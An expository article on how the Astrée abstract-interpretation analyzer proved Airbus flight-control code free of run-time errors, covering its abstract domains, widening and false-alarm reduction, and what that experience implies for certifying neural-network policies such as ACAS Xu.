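# Abstract interpretation on flight software and what it implies for certifying learned policies

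## What are abstract interpretation and a learned policy?

Abstract interpretation is a theory for using a program's code to compute bounds that cover every possible run. If those bounds exclude every error, no run can produce one, and an engineer has a proof without executing the program. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) gave the theory its general form. Its main product in aviation is Astrée, a code analyzer that checks flight-control software for run-time errors, which are operations with an undefined or forbidden result, such as division by zero.

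A learned policy is a function from observations to actions whose parameters come from training. It is usually a neural network, and its actions steer something physical, such as an aircraft.

### The set of all runs

A run of a program is a sequence of states. Each state records the computer's current place in the code and the value of every variable. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* draws a run as a curve, with time along one axis and the variables' values along the other. A program is then a set of curves, one for each possible sequence of inputs from its environment. The erroneous states form a forbidden zone in the same picture, and verifying the program means showing that no curve enters that zone.

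For errors of this kind it is enough to know which states the program can reach, in whatever order. Write $I$ for the set of initial states and $s \to s'$ when one step of the program leads from $s$ to $s'$. The reachable states form the smallest set $R$ that satisfies

$$R = I \cup \{\, s' : s \to s' \text{ for some } s \in R \,\}.$$

This describes a procedure that starts with the initial states, adds every state one step away, and repeats until it finds nothing new. The procedure is exact, but it may never finish. Finite computer memory guarantees that it finishes in principle, but a program with just ten 32-bit variables has $2^{320}$ possible memory contents, too many to enumerate in practice.

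No method gets around this for all programs, because the question is undecidable. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, explains that any automatic tool will draw wrong conclusions, reach no conclusion, or fail to stop on infinitely many programs. Tools based on abstract interpretation always stop and are always sound, meaning they never report a property as proved when some run violates it. The tradeoff is that their answers can be inconclusive. Testing finds real errors, but it covers only some of the runs, so it can miss errors in the others.

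### Bounds in place of runs

The analyzer cannot compute $R$ exactly, so it computes a larger set $R^\sharp$ that contains $R$. If $R^\sharp$ does not overlap the set $B$ of bad states, then neither does $R$, which completes the proof. The hard part is finding an $R^\sharp$ that is simple enough to compute but tight enough to avoid $B$.

An abstract domain is the family of shapes or constraints a tool uses to express bounds, together with the operations for calculating with them. The simplest useful one is the interval domain, which keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each variable. Adding two intervals gives $[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\,b+d]$. Where two branches of a program meet, the analyzer takes the smallest interval that contains both results. The result of each operation must include every value that could occur, though it may include others, so the analysis remains sound from one line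 to the next.

Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, give an example short enough to work by hand. Let X be an integer for which the analyzer has found the interval $[0,10]$, and let the program continue with two lines:

```
Y = 1/X;
Z = 1/X;
```

At the first line the interval contains zero, so the analyzer raises an alarm, a warning that an error may occur at this point. The program's behavior is undefined from that line on in any run where X was zero, so the analyzer drops those runs and continues with X in $[1,10]$. If Y is also an integer, it is in $[0,1]$, because C discards the fraction. At the second line X can no longer be zero, so the analyzer raises no alarm.

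The absence of a second alarm applies only to runs that got past the first line without an error. Someone who wrongly dismisses the first alarm loses the guarantee for everything after it, so Souyris and Delmas insist that engineers account for every alarm.

The alarm points to a real bug if some run of the program can set X to 0. If the interval $[0,10]$ includes 0 only because the bounds are loose, the alarm is false.

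Careful code can trigger false alarms. Suppose an integer X ranges from −10 to 10, and the program checks that X is not zero before dividing by it. No run divides by zero. But a single interval cannot include values on both sides of zero without including zero itself, so the smallest interval that holds both −10 to −1 and 1 to 10 is $[-10,10]$, and the analyzer raises an alarm. A finer domain that Bertrane and colleagues describe keeps one interval for the negative values and another for the rest, here $[-10,-1]$ and $[1,10]$, which removes the alarm without any change to the program. Finer domains generally take more computing time. They also cannot eliminate false alarms entirely, because undecidability guarantees that any sound tool will raise a false alarm on some correct program.

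### Loops, invariants and widening

Flight-control programs consist mostly of one big loop. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) describes a loop that reads the inputs, computes the outputs and the new internal state, writes the outputs, and waits for the next clock tick before repeating. An analyzer cannot step through such a loop pass by pass as it did through the two divisions, so it looks for a loop invariant, a property that holds every time execution reaches the top of the loop. The proof is by induction. The property must hold on first arrival, and if it holds before a pass, it must also hold after that pass.

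Bertrane and colleagues show the procedure on a counter that starts at 1 and grows by 2:

```
x = 1; while (true) { x = x + 2; }
```

An interval $X$ that is invariant for this loop must contain the starting value and everything that one more pass can produce, so the analyzer looks for a solution of

$$X = [1,1] \cup (X + [2,2]).$$

Repeated substitution gives $[1,1]$, then $[1,3]$, then $[1,5]$, and so on forever. The analyzer avoids this endless sequence by widening, an operation that compares two successive intervals and extends the result to infinity in any direction where the bound has moved. Between $[1,1]$ and $[1,3]$, the lower bound is unchanged and the upper bound has moved, so widening yields $[1,+\infty)$. Another pass changes nothing, so the analyzer has its invariant. The result is sound because it contains both input intervals. The procedure must stop because each bound can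 jump to infinity only once.

Widening loses precision. If the endless loop is replaced by `while (x < 100)`, widening still produces $[1,+\infty)$. On a real machine, this would trigger a false alarm for integer overflow, since x never exceeds 101. Analyzers therefore follow widening with narrowing, a second round of passes that starts from the wide interval and tightens its infinite bounds. The body runs only while x is below 100, so x lies in $[1,99]$ at the start of the body and in $[3,101]$ at the end. Only values of 100 or more leave the loop, so x lies in $[100,101]$ on exit. A second abstract domain, which records whether a number is odd or even, can rule out 100. Together, the two domains give exactly 101, the value that the program computes.

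A single counter is an easy case. When several variables affect one another on every pass, the bounds can grow even without widening. This happens, for example, in the wrapping effect, where the chosen shape fits the true set of values poorly and each pass encloses the set in that shape again.

### Networks, policies and closed loops

A neural network is also a program, though a monotonous one. It passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. In the networks that matter here, each hidden layer computes

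$$V_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i V_{i-1} + B_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x).$$

Here $V_{i-1}$ is the list of values from the previous layer, $W_i$ is a table of weights, $B_i$ is a list of constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The output layer usually leaves out the maximum. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the outputs fit a set of examples. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a miniature network with one input, two hidden units and one output. A network of this shape can compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which always equals $x$. For example, an input of 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3.

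Each ReLU unit either passes its value on or returns zero. For any fixed choice of which units do which, the network is a linear function. The network has no loops, so every run ends after the same number of operations and undecidability is not a problem. But with $n$ units, there can be up to $2^n$ such choices to check. Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case.

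A network becomes a policy when its outputs select an action. Let $\theta$ stand for all the trained weights and constants, and let $Q_\theta(o,a)$ be the score that the network assigns to action $a$ after observation $o$. The policy is

$$\pi_\theta(o) = \arg\max_a \, Q_\theta(o,a),$$

the action with the highest score. Freedom from run-time errors, the property that Astrée checks, has little to do with whether this is a good action. For ordinary control software, Blanchet and colleagues could treat such errors as departures from the intended semantics, what the designers meant the program to do.

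The action then changes the world, and with it the next observation. A controller together with the physical system whose state it reads and changes is a closed loop:

$$s_{k+1} = f\big(s_k,\ \pi_\theta(h(s_k))\big).$$

Here $s_k$ is the physical state at step $k$, $h$ describes what the sensors report about it, and $f$ describes how the system moves under the chosen action. The reachable set of a closed loop obeys the same kind of equation as the reachable states of a program. Both sets consist of the initial states and every state that repeated steps can produce from them, but a step of the closed loop includes a neural network and the system's physical dynamics.

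### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on verifying learned policies uses one example, ACAS Xu, which is the version for unmanned aircraft of the ACAS X family of airborne collision avoidance systems. In an encounter with another aircraft, called the intruder, its horizontal logic issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at a weak rate (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong one (3 degrees per second). The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

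The original logic is a lookup table, not a neural network. Its designers modeled encounters probabilistically and computed a score for each advisory at every point on a grid over the seven quantities. In flight, the system looks up the nearest grid point and takes the advisory with the best score. The full table ran to hundreds of gigabytes, according to Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). Thinning out the grid reduced it to a little over 2 gigabytes, still far above the limit of about 120 megabytes that they thought older avionics could take. Even the latest variants of one flight management computer have only 512 megabytes of memory, according to Christensen, Stefani and colleagues in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

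Julian and colleagues trained a network to imitate the table. One large network needed 2.4 megabytes but took fifty times as long as a table lookup, so they replaced it with 45 small ones. Each small network covers one combination of the five previous advisories and nine values for the time to loss of vertical separation, and takes the five remaining inputs. In the set that Katz and colleagues examined, each network has six hidden layers and 300 ReLU units in total, and all 45 together take less than 3 megabytes. The best advisory in that set has the lowest score, so the policy formula needs a minimum instead of the maximum.

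In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks of Julian and colleagues led to about 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. That is encouraging, but Julian and colleagues say that simulation cannot guarantee correct behavior in every state.

The networks look worse when compared with the tables point by point. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues checked five of the 45 networks against the certified tables. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99 percent of the states where its output was clear of conflict, but on only 57 to 70 percent of those where its output was a turn. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent agreement on turns for a network of their own. The grids in the two papers differ in size, so part of the gap may come from scoring networks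 against a table they weren't trained on.

Boniol and colleagues also compressed the advisories exactly, without a network, into 2 to 3 megabytes per table. This removes much of the original reason for the networks, at least for encounters with a single intruder. With several intruders, the system needs the scores, which the exact compression leaves out. The networks are still used as test cases for verifiers (tools that examine neural networks). They were among the benchmarks in the 2026 round of the yearly verifier contest, on which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

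Most work on the ACAS Xu networks analyzes each network alone, for instance checking whether it can ever output "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead. Bak and Tran, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), object that the system exists to prevent collisions, and whether two aircraft collide depends on the closed loop of network and aircraft.

How could an analyzer prove that no run of a large flight-control program ends in a run-time error, with few or no false alarms? Which lessons of that work still hold for certifying a neural network that controls a physical system?

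## How did an analyzer prove flight-control code free of run-time errors?

The best-known run-time error in aerospace destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, in 1996. Its guidance software converted a floating-point number to a 16-bit integer that was too small to hold it. Kästner, Wilhelm and colleagues use the accident in *Astrée* (2010) to explain why such errors matter. Airbus wanted proofs because of the cost of testing. Mauborgne, a member of the original team, explains in the lecture slides *ASTRÉE* that in 2001 the company was planning a big airplane with more functions under software control, and that testing the much bigger programs this required could not give enough confidence at an acceptable price.

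Existing alternatives did not suit Airbus. It had no formal specifications to prove its programs against, and it could not hire experts in formal proof or investigate large numbers of false alarms. Bug-hunting tools were little help because strict production rules left few bugs to find. Proofs with human guidance required far too much labor. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, in *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer*, mention 600 person-years for 80,000 lines of C.

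Airbus took part in Daedalus, a European project on validating critical software by static analysis, along with academic groups and two tool companies, AbsInt and Polyspace. Patrick Cousot argued that specializing an analyzer to one class of programs could make it both more precise and faster on that class. In December 2001, eight researchers, based mainly at the École normale supérieure in Paris, informally started work on such an analyzer.

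Astrée's developers began with 10,000 lines of avionics code and had a complete proof by June 2002. The control program of the Airbus A340, ten times as long, took until autumn 2003. Airbus then decided to use Astrée on the A380, which was still in development. According to Mauborgne, the A380's program had 700,000 lines and 30,000 global variables, and the analysis took six hours and raised no false alarms.

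Airbus patches the software of its airplanes for more than 20 years, so it needed a supplier that would support Astrée for as long. The decision to sell AbsInt the rights to develop and distribute the tool came in 2008, and the commercial version appeared in February 2009. AbsInt's undated flyer *Astrée* lists users in aerospace, the car industry, medical products and nuclear energy. The tool now also handles C++ and detects data races, in which parallel tasks use the same memory without coordination. AbsInt's *Downloads* page listed 25.04 as the current version in spring 2025 and the next version as due that October.

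### One loop and ten thousand variables

The Airbus programs are very similar. Control engineers draw block diagrams, and a generator turns each diagram into a long sequence of calls to a few hand-written macros. Bertrane and colleagues describe a main loop that starts a new pass every 10 milliseconds for up to 10 hours, or 3.6 million passes.

The code leaves out much of what makes C hard to analyze. It has no recursion or dynamic memory allocation, and it uses pointers only in simple ways. An analyzer can therefore list every variable before the analysis starts and analyze each function call as if the function's code were written there.

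Other features make the analysis harder. The number of global variables grows with the length of the code, reaching about 10,000 in the 132,000-line program that Blanchet and colleagues analyzed in their 2003 paper. Nearly all of them depend on one another through the main loop, so the analyzer cannot ignore any part of the program. The generator also scatters related computations across the source files. When the team first read the numerical code, they found it "both rather complex and completely incomprehensible for the neophyte."

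About half of the variables hold floating-point numbers, whose arithmetic does not follow the rules of ordinary algebra. Kästner and colleagues give a program that computes (x + a) − (x − a) for a = 1 and a very large x. The answer should be 2, but the program prints 134,217,728 because it stores x + a and x − a in single precision, which rounds them to different neighboring numbers. An analyzer that treated such variables as real numbers would be unsound.

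Engineers state a range for each sensor input, and Astrée allows the input to take any value in that range on every pass, regardless of what the program previously sent to the actuators. The analysis therefore does not include the airplane's response to those commands. Bertrane and colleagues point out that a closed-loop analysis would also need a model of the physical system.

### Memory states as shared trees

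A textbook analyzer keeps a list of intervals, one for each variable, at every point in the program. One list for 10,000 variables takes little memory, but with all function calls expanded there are millions of points. Astrée instead works through the code in the order of execution, as an interpreter would, and keeps only the current list and a copy for each unfinished branch or loop. The number of copies depends on how deeply branches and loops are nested, and a dozen or so is enough for most programs. At each loop, the analyzer repeats the body without raising alarms until it has an invariant, then makes one more pass to check every operation and raise any alarms.

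Merging also took a lot of computation. After every `if`, the analyzer combines the lists from the two branches. If it compares all the entries each time, the work grows with the square of the program's length, because longer programs have more variables and more branches. The first versions of the analyzer worked this way, storing the intervals in arrays for instant access to any entry, and were far too slow.

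Two branches usually differ in only a few variables, so the team stored the intervals in a balanced binary tree that lets the merge procedure skip most of the unchanged ones. Each interval sits at a node. Changing one variable creates new nodes only on the path from the root to that variable, and the old and new trees share all other nodes in memory. When the merge procedure reaches a subtree that both branches share, it returns that subtree without visiting the nodes below. For $m$ changed variables out of $n$, the work is proportional to $m \log n$. With three changes among 10,000 variables, the merge visits roughly 40 nodes instead of 10,000 entries. On the first 10,000-line program, this data structure made the analysis seven times faster.

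### Intervals, octagons and polyhedra

Intervals take little computation to track but don't record how variables relate to one another. In *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a rate limiter, a routine that makes an output Y follow an input X but changes Y by at most D on each pass. X lies in $[-128,128]$, D lies in $[0,16]$, and Y starts at 0. On each pass, the program saves the previous output as S and computes R = X − S. If R is strictly between −D and D, Y becomes X. If R is −D or lower, Y becomes S − D, and if R is D or higher, Y becomes S + D.

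Y only moves toward X, so it never leaves $[-128,128]$. With intervals, however, the analyzer cannot prove any bound. If Y is in $[-M,M]$ before a pass, then so is S, and S − D can be as low as $-M-16$. The bound grows by 16 on every pass, so no value of $M$ is large enough.

An octagon is a set of constraints of the form $\pm x \pm y \le c$ on pairs of variables, named for the shape it has in two dimensions, with at most eight sides. For the rate limiter, an octagon can record that R + S lies in $[-128,128]$, because R + S equals X. In the branch that sets Y to S − D, R is at most −D, which is at most 0, so S is at least −128 and S − D is at least −144. The other branch gives an upper limit of 144 in the same way. Any interval $[-M,M]$ with $M \ge 144$ is therefore an invariant. Astrée computes $[-261,261]$, which is twice as wide as the true range but still far from overflowing.

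Polyhedra would do better. They allow any linear inequality, including R = X − S, which relates three variables, and from that relation the exact range follows. The difference in cost is large:

| Domain | Constraints | Cost for $n$ variables |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | $a \le x \le b$ | memory and time proportional to $n$ |
| Octagons | $\pm x \pm y \le c$ | memory proportional to $n^2$, time to $n^3$ |
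| Polyhedra | any linear inequality | exponential |

Polyhedra also had no sound treatment of floating-point arithmetic at the time, and even octagons were added late. The 2002 prototype by Blanchet and colleagues had no domain for relations between floating-point variables, because rounding errors made the bounds drift at every iteration and they had found no satisfactory solution. The 2003 version first replaces each floating-point expression with a formula over the real numbers plus an allowance for rounding, so the octagon domain only has to handle real numbers. For example, if X and Y lie in $[-100,100]$, single-precision X + 2Y becomes the real number X + 2Y, give or take about 0.00006.

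Many counters in these programs record external events and rise by at most one per pass, so they cannot exceed the clock, which counts passes. This relation is so common that Astrée handles it with a separate method that takes less computation. For each variable $x$, it keeps three intervals instead of one: for $x$, for $x$ minus the clock and for $x$ plus the clock. If a counter minus the clock is never positive and the clock stops at 3.6 million, the counter cannot overflow a 32-bit integer.

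### Small packs of variables

A single octagon over 10,000 variables would still take too much computation, since the cube of 10,000 is a trillion. But most pairs of variables in a flight-control program have no useful relation. Before the analysis, Astrée scans the source code and forms a small group of variables, called a pack, for each block in curly braces. The pack contains the variables that appear in a linear assignment or test in that block. Each pack gets its own octagon, and Astrée keeps no octagon constraints between variables that never share a pack.

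Preprocessing shrinks the 132,000-line program to 75,000 lines, for which Blanchet and colleagues obtained 2,600 octagons averaging four variables each. Since $2{,}600 \times 4^3$ is about 166,000, the work falls by a factor of several million compared with one large octagon. Longer programs have more packs but not larger ones, so the work grows only in proportion to code length. The team also considered larger packs that take in the surrounding blocks, but these did not improve precision.

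After each run, Astrée reports which octagons tightened a bound, and only 400 of the 2,600 had done so. A run on the largest program with only the useful packs took 40 minutes instead of 1 hour 40 minutes, and 150 megabytes of memory instead of 550. An old list remains safe after someone edits the program, because a missing octagon can make the bounds looser but never wrong. The team therefore ran the full analysis at night to refresh the list and used the short version during the day. AbsInt is still improving packs, and its *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* includes better precision for octagon packs that the tool forms during the analysis.

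### Decision trees for stored tests

The code generator has a habit that few programmers share. It evaluates a test, stores the result in a boolean variable, does something else, and uses the stored result later:

```
B = (X == 0);
if (!B) Y = 1/X;
```

The division is safe, but neither intervals nor octagons can express why. With X in $[0,10]$, the analyzer needs to record that X is 0 when B is true and lies in $[1,10]$ when B is false. A decision tree does this by branching on the values of booleans and keeping a separate set of intervals at each leaf.

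A tree over $k$ booleans can have $2^k$ leaves, and these programs contain thousands of booleans, so the trees need packs too. The team first formed packs by following only direct copies of one boolean to another. These packs had at most four booleans and removed dozens of false alarms. A broader rule, which followed any boolean expression, removed more alarms but produced packs with up to 36 booleans, and a tree of that size can have 69 billion leaves. The team then capped the number of booleans per pack and found by experiment that a cap of three, which allows at most eight leaves, made the analysis both fast and precise.

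### Delaying a merge

Control software often stores a curve as a table of straight segments. It finds the segment that contains the input and applies that segment's formula. The 2002 paper on the prototype has an example with four segments. The output is −20 for inputs below −10, twice the input between −10 and 10, and 20 above that. For segment $i$ the code computes

$$r = (x - t_i)\,c_i + d_i,$$

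where $t_i$ is a reference point, $c_i$ the slope and $d_i$ the output at the reference point.

The true output always lies in $[-20,20]$. Suppose $x$ can be anywhere in $[-100,100]$. If the analyzer merges the four cases as soon as the program has found the segment, it loses the link between $x$ and $i$. It can then only combine the full ranges, $t_i$ in $[-10,10]$, $c_i$ in $[0,2]$ and $d_i$ in $[-20,20]$, which gives $[-240,240]$.

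Trace partitioning postpones the merge until after the formula. The analyzer evaluates the formula separately for each segment, so the slope of 2 applies only to inputs between −10 and 10. Merging the four results then gives $[-20,20]$. The technique is named for traces, or execution histories, because it separates cases by the path the program took to reach this line.

Keeping the cases separate for long would take too much computation, because every `if` whose branches stay separate doubles the number of memory states, and a loop with $k$ separate passes multiplies it by $k$. The team improved on earlier work by making the partition temporary. In the 2003 version, users selected a few functions to partition, and the analyzer merged all the cases when each function returned. Later versions also use heuristics to decide where to split and merge.

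### Widening in steps

Ordinary widening sends any moving bound straight to infinity, and narrowing cannot always bring it back. Take a counter that rises only when some input is true, and that the program resets to 0 when it exceeds a limit $n$:

```
if (b) { x = x + 1; if (x > n) x = 0; }
```

Once the upper bound of $x$ is infinite, another pass does not make it finite. The test against $n$ may not run on a given pass, so the analyzer also has to keep the old, unbounded values.

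Astrée therefore widens through thresholds, a finite list of numbers that ends with infinity. When an upper bound increases, the analyzer raises it to the next number in the list. If $n$ is in the list, the counter's range becomes $[0,n]$ and another pass leaves it unchanged, so that range is an invariant.

Floating-point variables rarely need such exact thresholds. Kästner and colleagues include the assignment X = 0.9X + 35 in one of their examples, with X starting at 5. The values climb toward 350 and never reach it. Suppose the thresholds are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The first pass gives 39.5, so the analyzer raises the bound to 100. From 100 the next pass gives 125, so the bound becomes 1,000. From 1,000 the next gives 935, which is within the bound, and the search is over. In general, for an assignment $X = \alpha X + \beta$ with $0 \le \alpha < 1$ and starting value $x_0$, any threshold

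$$M \ge \max\left(|x_0|,\ \frac{|\beta|}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

is enough. A list of numbers that grow by a constant factor will contain a suitable $M$ for almost any such assignment, and nobody has to work it out.

A denser list of thresholds gives tighter bounds but takes more iterations. In the team's early experiments, the spacing hardly mattered. Once they had fixed the larger causes of imprecision, they had to move the thresholds closer together to remove some remaining alarms. Thresholds don't work for digital filters, in which each output depends on two earlier ones, so the analyzer needs a domain of ellipsoids to handle them.

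### What a full analysis costs

For the 132,000-line program, the main loop's invariant fills a 4.5-megabyte text file. It contains about 82,000 constraints, of which 38,300 come from octagons and only 100 are decision trees. It also contains more than 16,000 floating-point constants, at most 550 of which appear in the program's text. Many other proof methods require an engineer to supply the invariant by hand, which here would have meant finding all the remaining constants.

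Cousot and colleagues give figures for three larger runs in 2005, all on a single processor and without false alarms:

| Lines of code | Iterations | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 32 | 46 min | 599 MB |
| 226,000 | 51 | 3 h 57 min | 1.3 GB |
| 400,000 | 88 | 11 h 48 min | 2.2 GB |

In each case the analysis took about 1.2 seconds per thousand lines per iteration, so the time for one iteration grows in proportion to the program's length, as expected with packs and shared trees. The total time grows faster because the longer programs needed more iterations. By 2010, analyses of the two Airbus program families took between 2 and 53 hours.

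### A tool for one family of programs

Each of these techniques depends on a particular feature of the code. Packs that follow the curly braces work because related variables appear close together, and three booleans per tree are enough because the generator combines its tests in a limited number of ways. Bertrane and colleagues acknowledge that Astrée cannot analyze most C programs precisely and efficiently. The theory guarantees only that for any finite set of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision efficiently, and people still have to find that domain.

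The team also had to adapt the analyzer without changing the programs. Airbus allowed no change to the way it produced its code, so the team could not even ask for a library function in a form that was easier to analyze. They could not see the block diagrams either, because the rules for such software separate design from verification to keep the designers' unproved assumptions out of the proof. Many companies still forbid verification tools from modifying source code, and AbsInt later let users store hints for Astrée in a separate file.

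The first program family took three years, from 2001 to 2003. The second took about one, although its code was more complex, because the team could reuse many of the domains. From 2006 to 2008 the team analyzed software from the Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed European cargo spacecraft. The program had only 14,000 lines, but it described orientations with quaternions, groups of four numbers whose squares should add up to 1. Astrée needed a new domain to track that sum, and then finished in under an hour without false alarms. The program was a C version of flight software that ran in Ada, so the analysis tested the method but didn't prove anything about the code in orbit.

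Specialization also ties the customer to the supplier. Delmas and Souyris, writing from the Airbus side in *Astrée*, say that customers must disclose in detail how their programs work and provide representative examples. Any change to a program may make the analyzer too imprecise, and then the supplier has to extend the analyzer. Kästner and colleagues, some of them at AbsInt, are more optimistic and say that the settings for a program rarely need to change as it evolves. The two accounts are compatible if most changes keep the program within the family the analyzer was specialized for. The boundary of that family still seems to matter, because AbsInt warns that heavy use of C++'s abstraction features and templates can lead to unsatisfactory analysis times and results.

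### Execution time and rounding

Another AbsInt tool, aiT, checks whether each pass of the main loop finishes before the next clock tick, which Astrée does not do. It analyzes the executable code because execution time depends on the processor's caches and pipeline, and it uses abstract interpretation to bound the states they can be in. From those bounds it computes an upper limit on a task's running time. If the limit for a whole pass is below 10 milliseconds, no pass can overrun.

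A program without overflows can still compute inaccurate numbers, as in the subtraction that should have given 2. Fluctuat, a tool from the French research agency CEA, bounds the difference between a program's floating-point results and those of exact arithmetic. Astrée only has to allow for rounding when it checks for errors such as overflow, whereas Fluctuat measures the resulting loss of accuracy. By 2007, Delmas and Souyris counted both execution time and floating-point accuracy among the properties that analyzers of this kind could establish for complete safety-critical programs.

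## How were the false alarms brought down to zero?

An imprecise analysis does little harm in a compiler. If the compiler cannot prove that an array access is in range, it keeps a check in the program, which then runs slightly slower. Blanchet and colleagues mention that 5 to 15 percent of such checks typically remain. But when the goal is to prove that no error can occur, someone has to investigate every alarm. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a false-alarm rate of 5 percent on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years of work.

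That estimate is easy to believe. If one line in twenty raises an alarm, a 200,000-line program produces 10,000 alarms. Checking them at half an hour each takes 5,000 hours, or about three years for one person. *Varieties of Static Analyzers* (Cousot, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) also gives a figure of 10,000 alarms, for a million lines at a rate of only 1 percent.

People reviewing thousands of alarms also make mistakes, and one mistake can undo more than one result. After most kinds of alarm, Astrée follows only the runs in which the error did not happen, as it did with the two divisions by X. Delmas and Souyris give a nastier case. The array `t` has four elements, `i` lies in $[0,10]$ and `x` is 1:

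```
t[i] = 0;
y = 1/x;
```

Astrée raises an alarm at the first line and continues the analysis assuming `i` is in $[0,3]$, so the second line looks safe. In a real run with a larger `i`, the first line can overwrite `x` with 0. The program then divides by zero at the second line, where Astrée raised no alarm. Integer overflow is less of a problem, because the program continues with a wrong number and Astrée can include every possible one in its analysis.

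### Refinement by the tool's makers

Blanchet and colleagues developed the analyzer on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could, in principle, treat every alarm as a fault in the analyzer. Ten years of operation can't prove that a program is free of run-time errors any more than ten years of testing can, but it was a good working assumption.

The 2002 prototype raised 1,200 false alarms on the 132,000-line program. In each round of refinement, the team picked a few alarms and read the program backward from them to find where the bounds had become too loose. Sometimes the existing domains could express the missing fact, but the analyzer had handled an operation too crudely or widened too far, so the team rewrote its handling of that operation or changed the widening. When no domain could express the fact, they designed a new one, as they did with decision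 trees for stored tests. They tried each change on small examples before analyzing the full program again.

They also tried to automate the backward reading with a slicer, a tool that extracts all the code that can influence a given line. The extracts were far too large to be useful, which is not surprising in a program where nearly all variables depend on one another. The team wanted a slicer that followed only the variables with poor bounds, but left that for later.

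A single refinement typically removed a few dozen alarms and sometimes hundreds, because the same pattern of code appears in many places and one loose bound can cause alarms in all the later code that uses the value. In the end 11 alarms were left, and only 3 on some versions of the program.

### The Airbus trial

Delmas and Souyris, who had not built the analyzer, described their own attempt at Airbus in two 2007 papers. The program they analyzed had about 200,000 lines after preprocessing and more than 10,000 global variables. Each full analysis took six hours on a PC.

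They first had to describe the program's environment. They stated the range of every input and the maximum number of passes through the main loop, and rewrote or removed some assembly-language functions. They also replaced library functions with simple stand-ins. The stand-in for sine, for example, specified only that the result lies between −1 and 1. The first analysis raised 467 alarms.

An alarm message gives the exact location of the suspicious operation, the chain of function calls that leads there, and the range that caused the alarm. The engineers looked up the ranges of the variables involved and worked backward through the program. Because the code came from block diagrams, they could write a range on each arrow of a diagram and look for a sudden increase that the design didn't explain. They began with functions that the program uses in many places. Once they suspected a piece of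 code, they copied it into a small program, gave its inputs the ranges from the full analysis, and experimented there without waiting six hours for each result.

One such increase occurred in SYNC, a macro that moves a signal gradually from one source to another. For one copy of SYNC, Astrée took an input range of about −5,000 to 6,700 and computed an output range of −1 million to 1.4 million. A second copy took that output as its input, and Astrée computed the full single-precision range for its result, which set off overflow alarms. None of the available settings helped. Astrée's developers used a small example from Airbus to find that the analyzer was widening intervals too often for this macro. They delivered a new version with an option to widen less often. Halving the frequency removed all the SYNC alarms and left 327 others.

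Many of these pointed to G_P, a function that interpolates in a two-dimensional table. Its last line divides by the difference between two entries, `C2[G2] - C2[R3]`. Anyone who reads the function can see that `G2` is always `R3 + 1`. In the table the engineers examined, each entry exceeds the previous one by more than 1, so the divisor is never zero.

Astrée had lost this fact by merging all possible values of `R3`, so its bounds on the divisor included zero. The engineers added a pair of directives that applied trace partitioning to those few lines, with a separate case for each value of `R3`. This one hint removed all the alarms inside G_P and many in later code that used its results, reducing the count from 327 to 11.

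At least two of the last 11 alarms were real. Souyris and Delmas show one of them:

```
MODULE_NUMBER = 0x80000000 + 0x38343031;
```

`MODULE_NUMBER` is a signed 32-bit integer, so its maximum value is 2,147,483,647. The programmer probably meant the first constant to be the lowest negative number. But under the C standard, a hexadecimal constant too big for a signed integer becomes unsigned, which makes the sum 3,090,427,953. The standard also says that the result of storing that number in `MODULE_NUMBER` depends on the compiler. Most compilers produce the value the programmer expected. Souyris and Delmas suggest writing the constant as `(-2147483647-1)`.

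The other real alarm concerned a division by the sum of two hardware inputs. The code checks that both inputs are at least 25, but then reads them again for the division. Since their values can change between the two readings, the check does not protect the division.

Neither paper explains the other nine alarms, but both report a final count of zero. Delmas and Souyris stress that a non-expert user from industry achieved this. That user had the tool's developers on call, though, and needed a new version of the tool to remove the first 140 alarms.

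Astrée's developers also had to help with a second program, which reformats data and is at the edge of the family of programs for which they had specialized Astrée. One alarm involved a table with data in positions 0 to 1,118 and filler after that. The program reads blocks of up to 342 entries from the table, starting as late as position 1,117, but no block has both the latest start and the greatest length. Astrée combined the two extremes and calculated that the program might read position 1,458. Partitioning restored the link between start and length, but the alarm remained until the developers improved how the interval and octagon domains exchange information.

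### What made an alarm treatable

Every alarm in the trial had a location and a cause in code that an engineer could read, and someone could say what that code was supposed to do. Souyris and Delmas attributed their success to being software engineers who "were not afraid of reading code" and to having learned enough about abstract interpretation to understand where the analysis loses precision. An inconclusive result on a neural network gives engineers much less to work with, because no programmer wrote the weights or can explain what any one of them was meant to do.

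Sometimes the code alone doesn't show whether an alarm is false. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a program that copies a switch position from a hardware input into an 8-bit variable. Astrée raises an alarm because the input could be any integer. If the switch has only eight positions, the alarm is false, but only someone who knows the hardware can tell. An engineer can then declare that the input lies between 0 and 7, which removes the alarm.

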